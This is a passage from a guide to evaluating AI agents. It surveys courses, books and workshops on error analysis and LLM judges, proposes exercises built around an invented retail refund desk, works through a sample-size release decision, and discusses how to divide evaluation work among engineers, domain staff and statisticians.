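Models have missed failures in classes taught by Husain and Shankar. In *How to Master AI Evals*, an interview with both teachers, Shankar says that when they give ChatGPT a flawed transcript and ask whether the assistant was correct, it answers yes. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, notes that ChatGPT missed the category "Did not invoke tool" during a lesson. A model may also group together failures that need different fixes. Husain and Shankar give the example of "app crashes after login" and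 "login takes too long", which a model might label "login issues".

These demonstrations date from 2025 and come from people who teach the method. Newer models may miss less. Researchers are also building systems that read whole collections of transcripts. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares several of these by asking each to find recurring errors, count them and quote the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the reports for part of the comparison, but its approval doesn't show that refund staff would have noticed the same problems.

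Husain and Shankar now recommend more automation than they did at first. In July 2025 they told teams to review at least 100 transcripts and leave the first reading to people. Since September 2026 they have recommended that an agent take over the search after the first 30 transcripts, while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They still recommend reviewing at least 100 in total.

Shankar's Error Discovery tool, which Husain (2026) describes in *Automating Error Analysis*, supports this way of working. It is a set of instructions for a coding agent, which builds a page for reading transcripts and selects a varied first sample. As the person writes notes, the agent updates the groups, checks earlier transcripts for each new problem and chooses what to show next. At the refund desk, the agent might find 15 more conversations in which a customer had two similar orders, but an employee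 would still decide whether each one was a failure.

*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* warns that tired reviewers can miss up to half the defects after looking at hundreds of samples. That is a good reason to read in short sessions and use software for searching.

### Courses, books and workshops

Husain and Shankar teach the best-known course, *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs* (product managers). By their own count, they have taught more than 5,000 people, up from about 700 in July 2025. The course covers the whole process, from recording transcripts to monitoring an agent in use, and includes optional coding homework. The next session starts on 30 January and costs $4,500. Their book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026), came out in October and covers similar material.

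Voss's workshop is a shorter introduction. Participants get a working agent that writes financial reports, and they read its transcripts, write graders and check them. In one exercise, an LLM judge marks all 13 reports as incorrect. Its explanations show that it rejected them over financial figures from 2026, which it had no evidence to check. When Voss gives a second judge the agent's research and asks whether each report is faithful to it, all 13 pass. This doesn't mean the agent has improved, and the research itself could still be wrong. The exercise teaches engineers to read a judge's explanations before they trust its score.

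Universities have also started to teach evaluation. A Stanford course on building agents includes lectures on test design, LLM judges and the difference between pass@k and pass^k. A similar course at the University of Pennsylvania (2026) covers diagnosing failures and systematic evaluation. Porfirio (2025) taught *Evaluating Generative AI Systems* at George Mason University, a course that spent two weeks on experimental design and two on statistics.

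| Teaching | Length | Intended for or required |
|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar's course | Eight weeks, 3–5 hours a week, plus 1–2 hours of optional homework | Engineers and product managers |
| Shankar and Husain's book | 240 pages | Software engineers and technical managers; rated intermediate to advanced |
| Voss's workshop | 2 hours 4 minutes | Some Python and basic knowledge of how models use tools |
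| Stanford's course | One term, two 80-minute classes a week, two assignments and a project | Stanford students |
| Porfirio's course | One term, one class a week and a project | Graduate students |

People who want to specialize can go on to *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), an online textbook with interactive code. It starts with validity, then covers reliability and test design.

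Engineers can also get help from a coding agent while they work. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) published instructions a coding agent can follow to audit an existing evaluation, write a prompt for an LLM judge, or compare a judge's verdicts with human labels. They warn that the audit catches common problems but isn't a complete solution.

I would start the retailer's engineers with the two-hour workshop, then have them read 30 transcripts from their own agent. The long course makes more sense for someone who will run evaluations regularly and wants to ask the teachers questions.

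### Does this teaching work?

There is little measured evidence that taking a course makes engineers better at evaluation. The page for Husain and Shankar's course has testimonials from respected developers, including Simon Willison, who praises Husain's worked example. Testimonials can show that students found the material useful, but satisfied students are more likely to write them. The enrolment count shows demand, but neither it nor the testimonials measure whether students find more faults or make better release decisions afterwards.

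The study of 21 student teams doesn't answer the question either, since their course didn't teach this kind of evaluation and the researchers didn't measure learning. In *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (2026), novice engineers said that university had done little to prepare them to use language models, and many had learned at work. When the researchers asked which teaching formats were effective, 39 respondents chose projects with industry. These answers can help in planning a course, but people don't always learn most from the format they prefer.

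A company could run its own small test of a course. Suppose eight of the retailer's engineers each read 20 transcripts containing ten planted faults. Four of them, chosen at random, then take the course while the others wait. Afterwards, all eight read a new set with another ten faults. If the trained engineers go from finding four faults on average to eight, while the others go from four to five, the course probably helped. Eight people are too few to detect a small benefit, but a company about to spend $4,500 per person would want a large one.

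### Four exercises for a team

The following exercises combine methods from this and earlier sections, and nobody has tested them as a course. They use the invented refund desk as an example, but a team should use its own cases instead. The exercises should fit into a day or two.

An engineer can start by labelling transcripts with a member of the refund staff. They separately read the same 20 transcripts, mark each pass or fail and note the first problem, which takes an hour at three minutes per transcript. They then discuss every disagreement. On transcript 4, the engineer might pass the agent because the refusal was correct, while the refund specialist fails it because it didn't tell the customer why. Husain and Shankar suggest asking what rule would have settled the question, which here could be "a refusal must name the rule it relies on". The pair writes that down and relabels the transcripts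 it affects. Low agreement at first is normal and gives them more rules to write.

Next, each engineer writes a grader in code for the supervisor limit and tries it on runs with known verdicts. A natural first version fails any run with an unapproved payment above £100. It correctly fails a run with an unapproved £240 refund for the mixer, but it wrongly passes transcript 3, which has two £60 payments. The engineer has to add up the payments for each request before applying the limit. The test runs should also include one in which a supervisor approved the £240 refund, to catch a grader that fails every large refund. The team can then write an LLM judge for the rule about refusals and compare its verdicts with the labels from the first exercise. Twenty transcripts are enough to find obvious mistakes in the judge's instructions, but far too few to measure its accuracy.

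For the third exercise, a colleague plants a faulty case among a dozen good ones. Suppose a customer ordered a kettle on 8 February, received it on 14 February and complained on 14 March. Staff count 28 days from delivery and would pay. The planted answer key is based on the 34 days since the order, so it requires a refusal. The agent pays in all five runs and fails all five. The engineers see the policy, the transcripts and the verdicts, and must decide whether the agent or the case is wrong. The colleague should also plant a fault that makes a bad run pass, such as a grader that checks the amount but not the order number, which engineers will miss if they read only the failures.

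The last exercise is a release decision. The retailer breaks even at about 145 mistakes a month, and its rule is that an agent may enter shadow mode only if the worst plausible result is below that. Two versions have each attempted 200 random cases once, and neither has broken a limit:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases passed | 188 (94%) | 194 (97%) |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 89.8% to 96.5% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
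| Plausible mistakes per month | 69 to 204 | 28 to 128 |

Version A doesn't qualify because it could make over 200 mistakes a month, although the best estimate of 120 would be acceptable. If it kept scoring 94%, the retailer would need about 1,400 cases to show that it beats the break-even point. Improving the agent is probably cheaper. Version B qualifies for shadow mode, but the engineers shouldn't report that it is as accurate as the staff, who make 60 mistakes a month.

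AI Analyst Lab's *How little is enough* similarly links sample size to decisions, using a margin of five points for a release. That margin is too wide for the refund desk, because the break-even rate and the staff's success rate are only about four points apart.

### Who can do which part

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this work and found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the shared testing software while domain experts and product teams write most of the test cases and run the evaluations themselves. It also encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute cases. These people know what users need, and they don't have to program because Anthropic's coding agent can turn their descriptions into code. This is one AI company's account of its own practice, and a retailer with one agent hardly needs a dedicated team.

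| Work at the invented refund desk | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Read transcripts, write cases and decide which refunds are correct | Experienced refund staff |
| Settle disputed cases | The policy's owner |
| Record transcripts, build the test copy and write code graders | Engineers |
| Write the LLM judge and compare it with human verdicts | Engineers and refund staff together |
| Plan the sample, correct for the judge's mistakes and compare the agent with staff | A statistician or an experienced evaluator |
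| Design realistic attacks | A security specialist |

Husain and Shankar suggest that engineers and product managers read transcripts together at first, since engineers notice technical faults and product managers notice unmet expectations. Later, someone who knows the users should lead the review. The review page should show that person the result, such as a confirmed refund, so they don't have to interpret tool calls.

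Engineers can find many faults without knowing the subject. Husain has often spotted agents that don't ask a follow-up question when a request is obviously vague. But outsiders can get facts wrong. In his workshop, Voss mistakenly thought the carmaker Rivian wasn't publicly listed, so he suspected that a report's delivery figures for the company were unsupported. A financial analyst would probably have known it was listed. Husain and Shankar recommend that engineers learn what experts look for by having one think aloud while reading a few transcripts, which can take as little as an hour.

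They think hiring outsiders to label transcripts is usually a mistake, because the team loses the understanding that comes from reading failures. They make an exception for outsiders who know the subject, such as the fourth-year medical students AnkiHub hired to evaluate medical content.

A specialist helps most with mistakes that produce a believable number, such as a margin of error calculated by treating repeated runs of one case as separate cases. A coding agent can do the arithmetic, but somebody has to notice that the runs are related.

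The retailer could manage without a specialist if the tool only drafted replies. Before handing work over to an agent, it should pay for a day or two of a specialist's time. Most of that time should come before anyone runs the test, because a statistician who sees only the finished results can correct the margin of error but can't make up for gift card requests missing from the sample.
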